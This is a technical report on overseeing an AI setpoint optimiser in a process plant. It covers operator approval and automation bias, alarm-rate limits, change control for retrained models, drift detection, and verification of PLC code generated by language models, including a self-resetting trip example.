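Warning people about AI errors has a limited effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified samples by their mix of dark and light cells. On the samples where the AI was wrong, participants without AI made errors 4% of the time, compared with 35% for those with AI and 32% for those with AI who had been warned. In a later phase, the error rates were 6% for participants who had never had the AI, 24% for those who had it without a warning, and 15% for those who had been warned.

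Many designs send only uncertain cases to a person, to save their attention. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered wrongly. Help based on the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. When people saw the model's outputs directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. An operator who receives only the optimiser's doubtful setpoints could likewise accept the wrong ones.

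Some evidence is more favourable. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings against defendants who don't respond, reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from correct advice than they lost from wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review that found people more often rely on AI too little than too much. In a plant, ignoring good advice usually only reduces efficiency, but it is dangerous if the advice is to cut the inflow.

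Results also depend on who takes part in a study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while all four that found no bias used experts on familiar tasks. This is some reassurance about experienced operators, although the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, after adjusting for age, practice performance and other differences. Training may explain part of this gap, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

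Experiments that give control-room operators wrong AI advice appear to be scarce. The closest recent study, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed the results of 87. One group received AI support that detected faults early and listed the steps to recover. In two simpler scenarios, a failed pressure controller and a failed nitrogen supply, this group recovered faster than a group with the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI.

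In the hardest scenario, where a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, the AI did not significantly change the error rate, but prioritising the alarms reduced it. The experiment compared good advice with no advice, so it did not measure how often participants would have followed bad advice.

### How many requests an operator can handle

Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many routine requests that they stop checking them. There is no established limit on the number of AI proposals a person should receive, but the process industry has long had one for alarms. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, gives benchmarks for the average number of alarms per operator when the plant is running steadily.

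| Average alarm rate | Assessment in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

The international standard IEC 62682 uses similar figures. It treats about six alarms an hour as acceptable, about 12 an hour as the most an operator can manage, and more than 10 in 10 minutes as an alarm flood.

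Suppose the optimiser makes 60 proposals in a 12-hour shift, or five an hour. That rate would be acceptable on its own, but if the operator also gets six alarms an hour, the total is 11, close to the limit. A proposal probably also needs more attention than an alarm, since the operator has to weigh evidence before answering. At two minutes each, 60 proposals take two hours of the shift.

CISA warns that incorrect AI alarms add to operators' mental load and can lead to further human error. The PLC should therefore hold back routine AI proposals during an alarm flood, when the operator has least time to judge them.

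### How many dangerous proposals get through

Even a manageable number of requests can let many errors through over a year. With two shifts a day, 60 proposals a shift come to 43,800 a year. If one in 500 is dangerous and operators catch 80% of those, the calculation is:

43,800 ÷ 500 = 87.6 dangerous proposals a year

87.6 × 0.2 = 17.5 dangerous approvals a year

These approvals do not lead directly to accidents, because the PLC's checks and the trip still apply after the operator approves an action. But if one in ten of these approvals brought the level to 3.8 m, there would be 1.75 demands a year on the trip, too many for the low-demand method. The approval step reduces the danger by a factor of five, less than the factor of ten that analysts may credit to an ordinary control system.

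The 80% is also generous compared with the mammography experiment. The table shows how the total changes if the owner alters one thing at a time.

| Change | Dangerous approvals a year |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5 |
| Operators catch 45.5%, the very experienced radiologists' score | 48 |
| Operators catch 90% | 8.8 |
| Operators catch 95% | 4.4 |
| A second reviewer independently catches 80% of what the first one missed | 3.5 |
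| The optimiser makes 12 proposals a shift | 3.5 |
| A safety filter removes 90% of dangerous proposals before anyone sees them | 1.8 |

Better screening helps most here. Operators would have to catch 98% of dangerous proposals to get the same result through vigilance alone, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they could. A filter that removes 90% of dangerous proposals is more realistic where the danger is known, such as too much inflow for the level.

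However, the dangerous proposals that pass the filter may be harder to spot because they involve risks its designers didn't foresee. If operators caught only half of these, 4.4 dangerous approvals a year would remain, still a quarter of the original number.

Reducing the number of proposals is the next best option and probably the cheapest. The owner could let the optimiser make small adjustments within a pre-approved range and require approval only for larger ones. This gives the calculated benefit only if dangerous proposals fall in the same proportion. If the optimiser drops 48 harmless requests and keeps the dangerous ones, the operator gains only more time to review each request.

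A second reviewer is less effective than the table suggests if both people look at the same faulty reading. If the second person catches only half of what the first one missed, 8.8 dangerous approvals remain, and every proposal takes two people's time.

Operators will also refuse some safe proposals. If they wrongly refuse 2% of them, they will make 874 unnecessary refusals a year, compared with 70 justified ones. A manager who sees that 12 out of 13 refusals were mistaken may press the operators to approve more. CISA advises owners to understand how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones, and the same comparison helps in judging the operators who review the system's proposals.

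An owner can measure the catch rate by mixing real proposals with test proposals, which are marked so that the PLC will never carry them out. Airport security does the same when it projects images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 test proposals, the estimated range for the true rate would be about 67% to 89%, which is rough but better than assuming 80%.

### Protection or a place to put the blame

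The first argument for mandatory approval is that operators may have information the optimiser lacks, such as a radio message that a contractor is about to close the outlet valve. CISA argues that human involvement provides context, helps to detect errors and keeps operators trained for emergencies. Approval also slows the AI down and records who agreed to what. Where the EU AI Act's oversight duty applies, an approval step may help an owner meet it.

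Critics reply that nominal approval mainly shifts blame to the operator. If the vessel overflows after an operator has pressed "approve", the log records a human decision. It may not record that the operator had 15 seconds to decide, saw only the optimiser's own readings and had been told to stop holding up production. The people who chose the optimiser and set the number of approval requests had far more influence over the outcome than the operator did.

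*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes the related moral argument that deferring to a system interferes with operators' agency and with their duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high. It proposes deliberate friction in the interface, including "reflection machines", which prompt people to reconsider a decision. On the vessel, the screen might prompt the operator to consider what would happen if the outflow dropped. Operators who saw this prompt 60 times a shift would soon click through it without thinking, so friction suits rare and serious decisions.

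A person who has time, independent evidence and real freedom to refuse can prevent accidents that no filter anticipates. Without those conditions, human approval adds little safety and can do harm if the owner relaxes other protections because of it. If a plant's records show that operators approve every proposal within three seconds, or that test proposals usually get through, the owner should stop counting approval as protection. CISA states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but those humans include designers and managers as well as the operator on shift.

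### Current practice

Power grids offer some of the clearest public examples. GridOptions, a tool used by the grid operator TenneT, suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, one of whom works at TenneT, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool that a transmission operator has deployed in a control room. The tool gives evidence for and against several options rather than one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say this reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on it. Viebahn et al. (2025) more cautiously describe GridOptions as "one of the first" such tools and report an evaluation of user experience, which is a separate matter from how often users catch the tool's mistakes.

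*Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* says that decision support tools still offer only one-way assistance and proposes a two-way exchange between operator and AI. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also describe a proposed grid assistant that alerts the operator early when it has low confidence in its action. The alert would give the operator more time, but it can't help when the AI has high confidence in a wrong action. AI4REALNET, the European research project behind their framework, plans for three levels of human control and AI automation in electricity, rail and air traffic, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*.

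Human approval of an AI's actions isn't always permanent. The operators of Google's data centres asked for automatic control because carrying out the AI's recommendations took them too much effort.

The IT services company Advania surveyed the market for industrial networks and found that AI has very little authority to act on them independently, the Finnish technology magazine ETN reports. Timo Lindfors, who heads Advania's network business, says that customers first want to know what the AI would do, why, and what the risks are. Staff then make the change themselves or let the AI carry it out. In many critical environments, a second expert already checks changes that people make, and Lindfors wants equivalent control over AI. He particularly wants the AI to provide a plan for reversing each change before it is made.

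Lindfors knows of no Finnish OT site where AI changes the network without human approval. He means the data networks that connect a plant's equipment, so this is only indirect evidence about AI that writes setpoints. His claim also rests on a supplier's knowledge of its market, not a survey of sites. Still, a bad network change can stop production or create a safety problem, and his requirements would suit the vessel's approval screen equally well.

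For office IT, by contrast, ETN's *Advania lupaa automatisoida yli 90 prosenttia tietoturvapoikkeamien käsittelystä* reports that Advania's new security service aims to handle more than 90% of security incidents automatically and cut response times from minutes to seconds. Waiting for human approval would defeat that purpose, and wrongly blocking an office account is usually much easier to correct than wrongly stopping a plant.

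## Change control for models, data and settings

Engineers choose the safety filter's limits, the fallback's switching level and the operator's approval range to suit one tested version of the optimiser. Later retraining the model, recalibrating a sensor or updating a server can change the setpoints even if the valves and wiring stay the same. Process plants use a formal procedure called management of change to review, authorise and record alterations before making them.

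### The US process-safety rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) made management of change a legal duty for many US chemical plants. The current text, 29 CFR 1910.119, is online in the eCFR as *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. It applies to processes that contain at least a set quantity of a listed chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of certain flammable gases or liquids. The rule would not apply if the vessel held water, but it probably would if the vessel held acetone, because at a level of 3.4 m it would contain more than five tonnes.

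Paragraph (l) requires the employer to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. These procedures must ensure that people address five considerations before any change.

| Consideration in the rule | Possible entry for a retrained inflow model |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | The old model overfills the vessel when the downstream filter blocks, and the new one has learned from past blockages |
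| Impact on safety and health | Whether the level will reach the trip more often, or rise faster |
| Modifications to operating procedures | The new normal range of inflow, and what to do if the model is withdrawn |
| Necessary time period | Permanent, or a trial that ends on a stated date |
| Authorisation requirements | Who has to approve the change |

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed part of the process starts up, and update the plant's safety information and operating procedures where necessary. The safety information includes safe upper and lower limits for flows. If a modification is significant enough to change the safety information, the plant needs a separate safety review before start-up.

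The rule does not name anyone who must authorise a change, so each employer decides. A guidance appendix in the eCFR suggests that a checklist reviewed by one authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. Those departments may not include anyone who can judge a model's test results, so a plant with an AI optimiser would do well to add such a person to the approvers.

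Individual setpoints don't need this procedure. Under the guidance, operators can adjust the process within its established limits and need a change review only to operate outside them. By the same reasoning, the optimiser can send its 8,640 setpoints a day without a review, but raising its maximum permitted inflow from 23 to 26 litres a second requires one.

### Whether a retrained model is a replacement in kind

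Paragraph (l) exempts a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A technician can replace a failed level transmitter with another that meets the same specification without a change review. The rule doesn't mention machine learning, so whether a retrained model qualifies is open to interpretation.

A supplier could argue that the new model satisfies the specification because it reads the same sensors, sends setpoints within the same range of 0 to 23 litres a second and passes the same acceptance tests. This is correct if the specification contains nothing else.

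But a specification like that leaves out most of what matters for safety. A transmitter's range, accuracy and materials largely determine how it will behave on the vessel, whereas a neural network's behaviour depends on its learned weights. Two networks that meet the same one-page specification could respond to the same blocked filter with setpoints of 10 and 20 litres a second. People also usually retrain a model to change how it behaves.

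The appendix, which is guidance and not binding text, supports this reading by listing "computer program revisions" among changes to equipment. It also lists changes to alarms and interlocks, many of which alter a single number, so the supplier would have a weak argument that learned numbers are exempt because they are data and not a program.

A retrained model should therefore go through review by default. The exemption seems to fit an identical copy of the approved model, such as one restored after a disk failure. It might also fit a model whose specification determines everything relevant to safety, though nobody can write such a specification for an opaque network. In the simple inflow formula discussed under TR 5469, the setpoint stays below the outflow at any level above 3.4 m, whatever positive number replaces 0.5. Engineers could specify a range of 0.3 to 0.7, check the whole range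 once, and then treat a newly fitted 0.6 as a replacement in kind.

### Modification under IEC 61511

IEC 61511 has its own clause on modifying the safety instrumented system (SIS). Before altering the trip, the owner needs a procedure for requesting the work and identifying the hazards it may affect, and then has to analyse whether the change would affect functional safety. If it would, the team returns to the earliest stage of the safety life cycle that the change affects. For example, raising the trip from 3.8 to 3.9 m would reopen the timing calculation. With a net inflow of 10 litres a second, the SIS would have 20 seconds to act instead of 40, and it needs 18.

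Nobody may begin work on a change without authorisation. The owner must also record the reasons for the change, the approvals and the tests, including tests to check that it has not disrupted anything else.

The clause does not directly cover the optimiser, which is outside the SIS. But as the earlier calculation showed, a retrained optimiser that drives the level to the trip point more often can make the SIS inadequate even if the SIS itself is unchanged. The request form for every model change should therefore include questions about the demand rate and the fastest possible rise in level.

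### What counts as a change

A model's output depends on much more than its learned numbers, called weights. The table lists the suggested minimum depth of review for each kind of change. A full review means a hazard review, all the regression tests and independent approval. A checklist goes to one authorised person, who can ask for further review.

| Change | Example on the vessel | Review |
|---|---|---|
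| Computer only | The same model and libraries move to an identical server | Checklist, with some test cases repeated |
| Weights | The data team retrains the model on last year's records | Full |
| Training data | An analyst deletes the blocked-filter records as outliers | Checklist now, full when someone trains on the new data |
| Preprocessing | The program averages the level over five minutes instead of one | Full |
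| Prompt | New instructions tell a language-model assistant to favour throughput | Checklist if it only explains alarms, full if it proposes setpoints |
| Thresholds | The fallback takes over at 3.45 m instead of 3.39 m | Full |
| Sensor calibration | A technician corrects a transmitter that read 5 cm high | Checklist, including a comparison with the training data |
| Supplier's hosted model | The supplier puts a new model behind the same name | Full, before the plant uses it |
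| The plant itself | Fitters install a wider outlet pipe | The usual plant review, plus the model's regression tests |

Some of these changes can matter even though they look small. A five-minute average of a steadily rising level gives the level as it was two and a half minutes ago. If the level is rising by 0.1 m a minute, the optimiser reads 3.35 m when the vessel is already at its 3.6 m ceiling. Because its target is 3.4 m, it may still act to raise the level. With the old one-minute average, it would have read 3.55 m.

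An engineer might raise the fallback's threshold to 3.45 m to reduce needless switching. At an inflow of 15 litres a second, the level can rise another 21 cm after the check because the valve is slow, so it could reach 3.66 m.

Even a repair can reduce the safety margin. While the transmitter read 5 cm high, the optimiser's target of 3.4 m produced a true level of 3.35 m. After the correction, the same target produces a true level of 3.4 m, which is 5 cm closer to the ceiling.

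Control code that a language model has written needs at least the same review as any other change to a PLC program.

If the full review required for most rows takes six weeks, people will start describing retraining as a "data refresh" to avoid it, or put off an update that would make the plant safer. Most of the tests can run automatically, which makes a full review much quicker to repeat, but the hazard review still takes people's time.

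Temporary changes make it easy to bypass the procedure. The guidance to the US rule warns that they have caused a number of catastrophes, and recommends a time limit for each one so that the change doesn't become permanent. If an engineer turns off the optimiser's rate limit for an afternoon's test, the PLC should restore the limit automatically that evening.

### The Hatch shutdown of March 2008

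A change can also begin on a computer that nobody regards as part of the control system. On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically from full power. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) traced the shutdown to a software update on a single computer in the plant's business network.

That computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronise data between the two. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. A spokeswoman for Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology operations, told Krebs that the engineer had not known the software would synchronise the machines or that restarting one would reset the other. Company technicians knew that certain business and control computers could communicate in both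 directions, but had not yet corrected this. The unit was off for 48 hours, and engineers afterwards physically removed the network connections between the affected servers.

The water level in the reactor really fell, according to the plant's notification in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008). This contradicts Krebs's report that the safety systems mistook the missing data for a fall in cooling water. The reactor had lost its feedwater, which replaces water boiled off as steam. It shut down when the level was 3 inches above the instrument's zero mark. The level kept falling to about 60 inches below zero, roughly 90 inches above the top of the fuel, before two backup systems restored it. One of them delivered an unsteady flow until operators took manual control.

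The plant filed that notification less than three hours after the shutdown, while the cause of the lost feedwater was still under investigation. The evidence linking the shutdown to the software therefore comes from Krebs's reporting and the company's comments to him, which are specific enough to be credible. The accounts are consistent if the reset disrupted equipment that supplied the feedwater, so that the water level actually fell. This is an inference, but it explains more than the version in which the water-level reading was false.

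*SCADA Fusion With Commercial Fission* (Horner, 2018) repeats the account in which the reading was false, and suggests that the plant might have avoided the shutdown if two components had been required to agree first. If the water level really was falling, two working sensors would have agreed, and the shutdown was correct. The remedy has to come earlier, in the review of the update.

The cost is also uncertain. Horner puts the replacement electricity at $5 million. An industrial-security consultant quoted by Krebs estimated that such shutdowns cost about $1 million a day, or about $2 million for two days.

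If the change form had recorded only the computer's purpose, the update would have looked like routine office maintenance. The form also needed to record which other machines the computer could write to and how restarting it would affect them. A change form for the vessel needs the same information about the database that supplies the optimiser's readings. If a restart fills that database with zeros, the optimiser may treat the vessel as empty and request the maximum inflow.

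### Fixed versions and learning in operation

Reviewers can approve a model only if they can identify it exactly. A useful version record covers the weights, the preprocessing code, any prompt, the thresholds and the software libraries. For each file, it includes a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from the file's contents. If one digit in the weights changes, the hash changes, so an engineer can confirm in seconds that the file on the server is the one the reviewers approved.

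The optimiser can also send its version number with each setpoint, and the PLC can reject setpoints from any version not on its approved list. This catches an accidental update but not a forged message.

With a hosted model, the plant owner has no access to the weights, so version pinning means requesting one exact release from the supplier rather than the latest. But suppliers withdraw old releases, so the contract should give the owner enough notice to test the next one, and the plant needs a fallback that works if the pinned release is withdrawn early. The owner also has to trust the supplier not to change a pinned release. Running a fixed set of test questions every night gives some independent evidence of this, though a language model's answers may vary slightly even when nothing has changed. If the owner can't pin the version, the hosted model should be used only for advice.

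Frozen weights stay fixed after approval. In online learning, the model instead adjusts its weights while it runs the plant, so it can adapt to gradual changes, such as wear, without manual retraining.

Online learning undermines the review because updates soon replace the approved version. If the weights change every hour and the regression tests take four hours, the plant will be running a model four updates newer than the one tested by the time reviewers read the results. There is also no obvious version to restore after a problem, because the error may have entered the weights days earlier. The model also learns from faults in the plant. If a level transmitter slowly starts to read low, for example, the model adapts to the false readings as if the plant itself had changed.

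TR 5469 allows learning during operation only where the AI cannot affect the safety function. The practical alternative is to train a copy of the model on a separate computer, using the plant's data, and submit a frozen version for review every month or quarter. The plant then runs a slightly outdated model, so someone has to monitor how outdated it has become.

### One retrained model, from request to rollback

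Suppose version 7 of the inflow model mishandles blockages in a downstream filter, which occur four times a year. The data team adds records and simulations of blockages to the training data and produces version 8.

The change request identifies the exact files by hash. It also records the reason for the change, who trained the model and on which data, and whether the change is permanent.

In the hazard review, engineers revisit the four constraints from the STPA. They check whether version 8 uses any new input that could fail, and whether it runs the vessel at higher levels or flows than before. An operator should take part, since operators know about conditions that may be missing from the records.

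Regression tests repeat a fixed set of scenarios to check whether a change has broken anything that used to work. The model has to run in a closed loop with a simulated vessel, so that the setpoints it chooses affect the readings it receives next. Engineers should run the scenarios once with the safety filter off, because the filter can hide the model's mistakes.

| Scenario | Requirement | Version 7 | Version 8 |
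|---|---|---|---|
| A normal day at 20 litres a second | Level stays below 3.5 m | Peak of 3.32 m | Peak of 3.41 m |
| Filter halves the outflow | Level stays below 3.6 m | Reaches the 3.8 m trip: fails | Peak of 3.47 m |
| Level transmitter freezes at 3.1 m | Setpoint rises by at most 1 litre a second in five minutes | Rises by 0.4 | Rises by 0.6 |
| Outlet valve opens slowly at start-up | No running setpoint until the valve has opened | Waits | Sends it 20 seconds early: fails |

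Version 8 handles the blockage that prompted the change, but it no longer handles start-up correctly, a known side effect of retraining. The team rejects it despite the improvement.

Both versions pass on the normal day, but version 8 goes above 3.35 m. With the slow inlet valve, the fallback has to take over by that level at this throughput. The old requirement of 3.5 m was too loose, so the team lowers it to 3.35 m.

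After more training, the team has to run version 9 through all four scenarios, not just the one an earlier version failed. It passes them all. If developers keep adjusting the model until it passes the same four tests, the tests gradually become part of the training, so reviewers should keep some scenarios hidden from the developers.

Approval should come from people who did not build the model and who can refuse approval without penalty. They approve a specific version of the model file, identified by its hash, so any later change to the file, even a last-minute improvement, cancels the approval.

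The team then chooses a time to install it. A weekday morning with steady flows and the developers on site is better than a Friday evening or a start-up. Version 9 has already run in shadow mode, on live data but without control, and the operators have been trained. The fallback runs the vessel during the installation, then control passes smoothly to the new model.

The request should also state what the team will monitor and what result would make them withdraw the model. For the vessel, they might withdraw version 9 if the filter changed more than 100 setpoints in a day, against the usual 30, or if the level ever passed 3.5 m. Two weeks without problems would show little about blockages, because at four blockages a year there is about an 86% chance that none will occur in that time. The team could repeat the withdrawal check after the first real blockage instead of closing the request on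 a fixed date.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. The first step is to switch to the fallback, which takes one control cycle. Restoring the previous version may take half an hour, and only works if someone has kept its preprocessing code, libraries and thresholds along with its weights. Before a new version is installed, an engineer should rehearse the whole restoration on a test system and compare the old model's outputs with its stored test results.

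Returning to version 7 also brings back the fault with blocked filters. If a technician has recalibrated the transmitter since then, the current readings may be unlike any that version 7 was trained on. The longer version 9 has been running, the less safe it is to assume that version 7 still fits the plant. After a few months, the fallback may be the only option that doesn't need retesting.

### Drift, a change that nobody requested

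Drift is the loss of a model's accuracy as the plant or its data move away from the training conditions, for example when deposits narrow a pipe or a flow meter wears. Nobody submits a change request for these changes, so the change procedure never starts. Under the guidance to the US rule, employers should establish ways to detect technical and mechanical changes as well as review proposed ones, and detection is more important when the system has an AI component.

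Engineers can detect many kinds of drift by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. Suppose the optimiser predicts the level one minute ahead, and once an hour a separate program subtracts the prediction from the measured level. During commissioning, these errors averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 1 cm.

A simple control chart raises an alarm when one error exceeds three standard deviations, here 3 cm. It catches sudden faults but is slow to notice a small, lasting error. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the errors, after subtracting a small allowance from each so that ordinary noise does not build up:

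new sum = old sum + error − 0.5 cm, or zero if the result is negative

The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 5 cm. In this example, deposits begin to narrow the outlet in the third hour.

| Hour | Error (cm) | Sum (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.1: alarm |

No single error reached 3 cm, so the control chart would not have signalled a problem. From the third hour on, the errors averaged 1.35 cm, so the vessel gained about 27 litres a minute more than predicted, or a little over 2% of a throughput of 20 litres a second.

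With a second sum for errors in the other direction, the CUSUM at these settings detects a lasting shift of 1 cm in about ten hours on average, compared with about 44 hours for the control chart. False alarms come roughly every 19 days with the CUSUM and every 15 days with the chart. These figures assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. On a real plant, one hour's error often resembles the last, which causes more false alarms, so engineers should set the limits using the plant's own records.

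The alarm shows that the model and the measurements disagree, but not which is wrong. Someone should first compare the level transmitter with the SIS's sensor and check the flow meters. A failed sensor needs repair, and a narrowing outlet needs cleaning by a technician. Retraining is the right response only if the plant has changed permanently, and the retrained model then goes through the normal gates. Until someone knows the cause, the owner can restrict the optimiser to a narrower range, or switch to the fallback if the errors are large.

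The alarm should never start retraining automatically. A model retrained on readings from a faulty transmitter would predict those readings well, and the CUSUM would return to zero even though the fault remained. Online learning has the same weakness, because if the outlet slowly closes, the model keeps adjusting to the change and its prediction errors can stay small.

Prediction errors also measure a model's performance only in conditions that have occurred. A model can predict ordinary days accurately for a year even though changes in the plant have made its response to a blocked filter much worse. Repeating the regression tests on an updated simulation every few months can catch some of these problems.

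### Change plans authorised in advance

Regulators in other fields have faced the same conflict between frequent retraining and slow review. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, the manufacturer describes the planned modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those modifications without a new application if it follows the plan, but the device must generally keep its intended use.

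The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar provision in Article 43(4). A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This would save the provider of a waterworks optimiser less work than it seems to, because providers of critical infrastructure systems can generally carry out the assessment themselves. The provision only determines whether the provider has to repeat the assessment and does not make online learning safe.

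An owner who buys a high-risk optimiser and retrains it outside the supplier's plan takes on the legal duties of a provider if the retraining amounts to a substantial modification.

A plant could write its own plan for the inflow model. The plan might allow retraining once a month on new data from the same sensors, with the same network layout, target level and limits. Every version would have to pass all the regression tests. The plant would do one hazard review for the whole plan, and each month one authorised person would confirm that the new version complied with the plan.

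The US process-safety rule requires employers to address the five considerations before any change. It doesn't clearly forbid addressing them once for a whole class of changes, and this is arguably enough as long as somebody checks that each new version belongs to the class. An employer relying on that interpretation should write down the reasoning.

Small permitted changes can add up. If the plan lets each version run the vessel 2 cm higher than the previous one, twelve monthly updates can raise the level by 24 cm, from 3.10 to 3.34 m. The plan should therefore limit how far any version can raise the level above that of the version in the original hazard review, perhaps to 5 cm.

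Differences between medical devices and plants limit how far the idea transfers. The FDA examines a device manufacturer's plan, but no outside body routinely approves an inflow model. The manufacturer can often test a new version on stored scans or readings from thousands of patients, while one vessel may have produced only a handful of blockages in its lifetime. The plant also has to test its model in a closed loop, where the model's output affects its later inputs, whereas a new reading of an old scan doesn't change the scan.

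Advance plans would therefore suit routine retraining within limits that the PLC enforces and an independent trip backs up. They would not suit changes to the trip, the safety filter or the fallback, because retraining the optimiser with less scrutiny is justified only if those stay the same. A modification to the plant should also suspend the plan until engineers have updated the simulation, because until then the regression tests would be based on the plant as it was before the change.

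## Control programs written by language models

A language model can make the vessel unsafe without being connected to it. If an engineer uses a model to write a PLC program, the model's mistakes stay in the controller as systematic faults, even though the model isn't used once the plant is running. The program is in one respect easier to manage than an AI optimiser, because people can read it, so engineers can use checks that don't work on a neural network.

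### A trip that resets itself

The 2013 edition of the standard IEC 61131-3 defines five languages for programming PLCs. Ladder diagram looks like relay wiring, function block diagram joins boxes with lines, and sequential function chart shows steps and the conditions for moving between them. Instruction list resembles assembly code. Structured text resembles Pascal, and most research on generated code uses it because language models handle such text well. *LLM4SFC* (2025) notes that the models do less well on sequential function charts.

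Suppose an engineer asks for a routine that shuts the inlet at 3.8 m and keeps it shut until someone resets the trip. A model returns this Structured Text:

```
IF Level >= 3.8 THEN
    Tripped := TRUE;
ELSIF ResetButton OR Level < 3.6 THEN
    Tripped := FALSE;
END_IF;
InletOpen := NOT Tripped;
```

The word OR lets the trip clear itself as soon as the level drops below 3.6 m, even if nobody has pressed the button. The routine compiles, and it looks reasonable because many tanks use a pump that stops at one level and restarts at a lower one.

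If the outflow is 1.2 m³ a minute and the optimiser wrongly keeps the inflow setpoint at 1.6 m³ a minute, the level falls from 3.8 to 3.6 m in 20 seconds with the inlet shut. The inlet then reopens, and the level returns to 3.8 m a minute later. The trip therefore acts 45 times an hour, whereas engineers may have assumed it would be needed once in ten years. Replacing OR with AND corrects the fault.

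### What the automatic checks catch

The compiler translates the program into instructions that the controller can run. It rejects misspelt names, missing END_IF lines and comparisons between a number and a switch position, but it accepts the vessel's routine with either OR or AND, since both are valid in that position.

Static analysis examines code without running it. It can find a variable that never receives a value, a branch that can never run, or two places that write to the same output. The faulty routine has none of these defects. A general-purpose tool has no rule that only a reset button may clear a trip, but a plant could add one.

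Model checking tests the program against a stated property. The model checker turns the program into a mathematical model and searches the states it can reach for one that breaks the property. CERN, the European physics laboratory, built a tool for this because testing alone left gaps, and Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez (2022), in *PLCverif*, describe its release as open-source software. For the vessel, the property in temporal logic is:

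G (level ≥ 3.8 → (inlet closed W reset))

G means "in every cycle", and W means "until", even if the awaited event never happens. The formula means that whenever the level is at or above 3.8 m, the inlet stays closed from that cycle until a person resets the trip, or forever if nobody does. The ordinary "until" of temporal logic would also require somebody to reset the trip eventually, which no program can guarantee.

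The model checker finds the fault in a sequence of two cycles. In the first, the level is 3.8 m and the routine trips. In the second, the level is 3.5 m and the inlet opens although nobody has pressed reset. A real level cannot fall that fast, but the checker lets the readings take any value unless engineers add a model of the vessel. The property holds for every possible sequence of readings if AND replaces OR.

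Proofs are harder to get for larger programs. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, ran a model checker on 32 generated programs that contained timers and got no conclusive result for any of their 174 properties. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, had an automated system write and verify programs for 100 tasks. The system verified all required properties for 11 tasks and ran out of time on 69. PLC engineers also rarely use formal methods. *Towards establishing formal verification and inductive code synthesis in the PLC domain* (2021) attributes this partly to the gap between the theory and the engineers' technical training.

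Simulation runs the program against a model of the plant. It exposes the fault in the vessel's routine only if the test continues after the trip until the level has fallen below 3.6 m. The test can also miss the fault if it compares outputs too rarely. In the 80-second cycle above, the inlet is shut for 20 seconds, so a single check at a random moment has a one-in-four chance of finding it shut and passing the routine.

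In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 157 generated programs that compiled but behaved wrongly. Comparing outputs only at the end of each test missed 98 of them, and comparing every fifth cycle missed 34. One program should have shifted four stored bits along by one place, but it updated them in the wrong order, so a new value overwrote all four at once. A reset two cycles later hid the error.

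A simulation also has to include slow and faulty equipment. Kim and colleagues describe a program that closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then lifts. If the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the workpiece. The vessel's start-up routine could have the same fault if it waited ten seconds for the outlet valve instead of reading the valve's position switch, and it would still pass every test in which the valve opened on time.

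### Review and download

An engineer who knows the plant can catch mistakes that no tool has a rule for, such as a trip that should also stop the downstream pump but doesn't. But reviewers can easily miss the difference between OR and AND in a long program, and people tend to accept plausible machine output, as the experiments on approval showed. A checklist helps, and the one Tu and colleagues wrote covers, among other things, commands that must never be active together, what happens when a sensor fails, and whether faults and resets drive equipment in the safe direction. The AI agent in their system applies the checklist itself, but a human reviewer could use it too.

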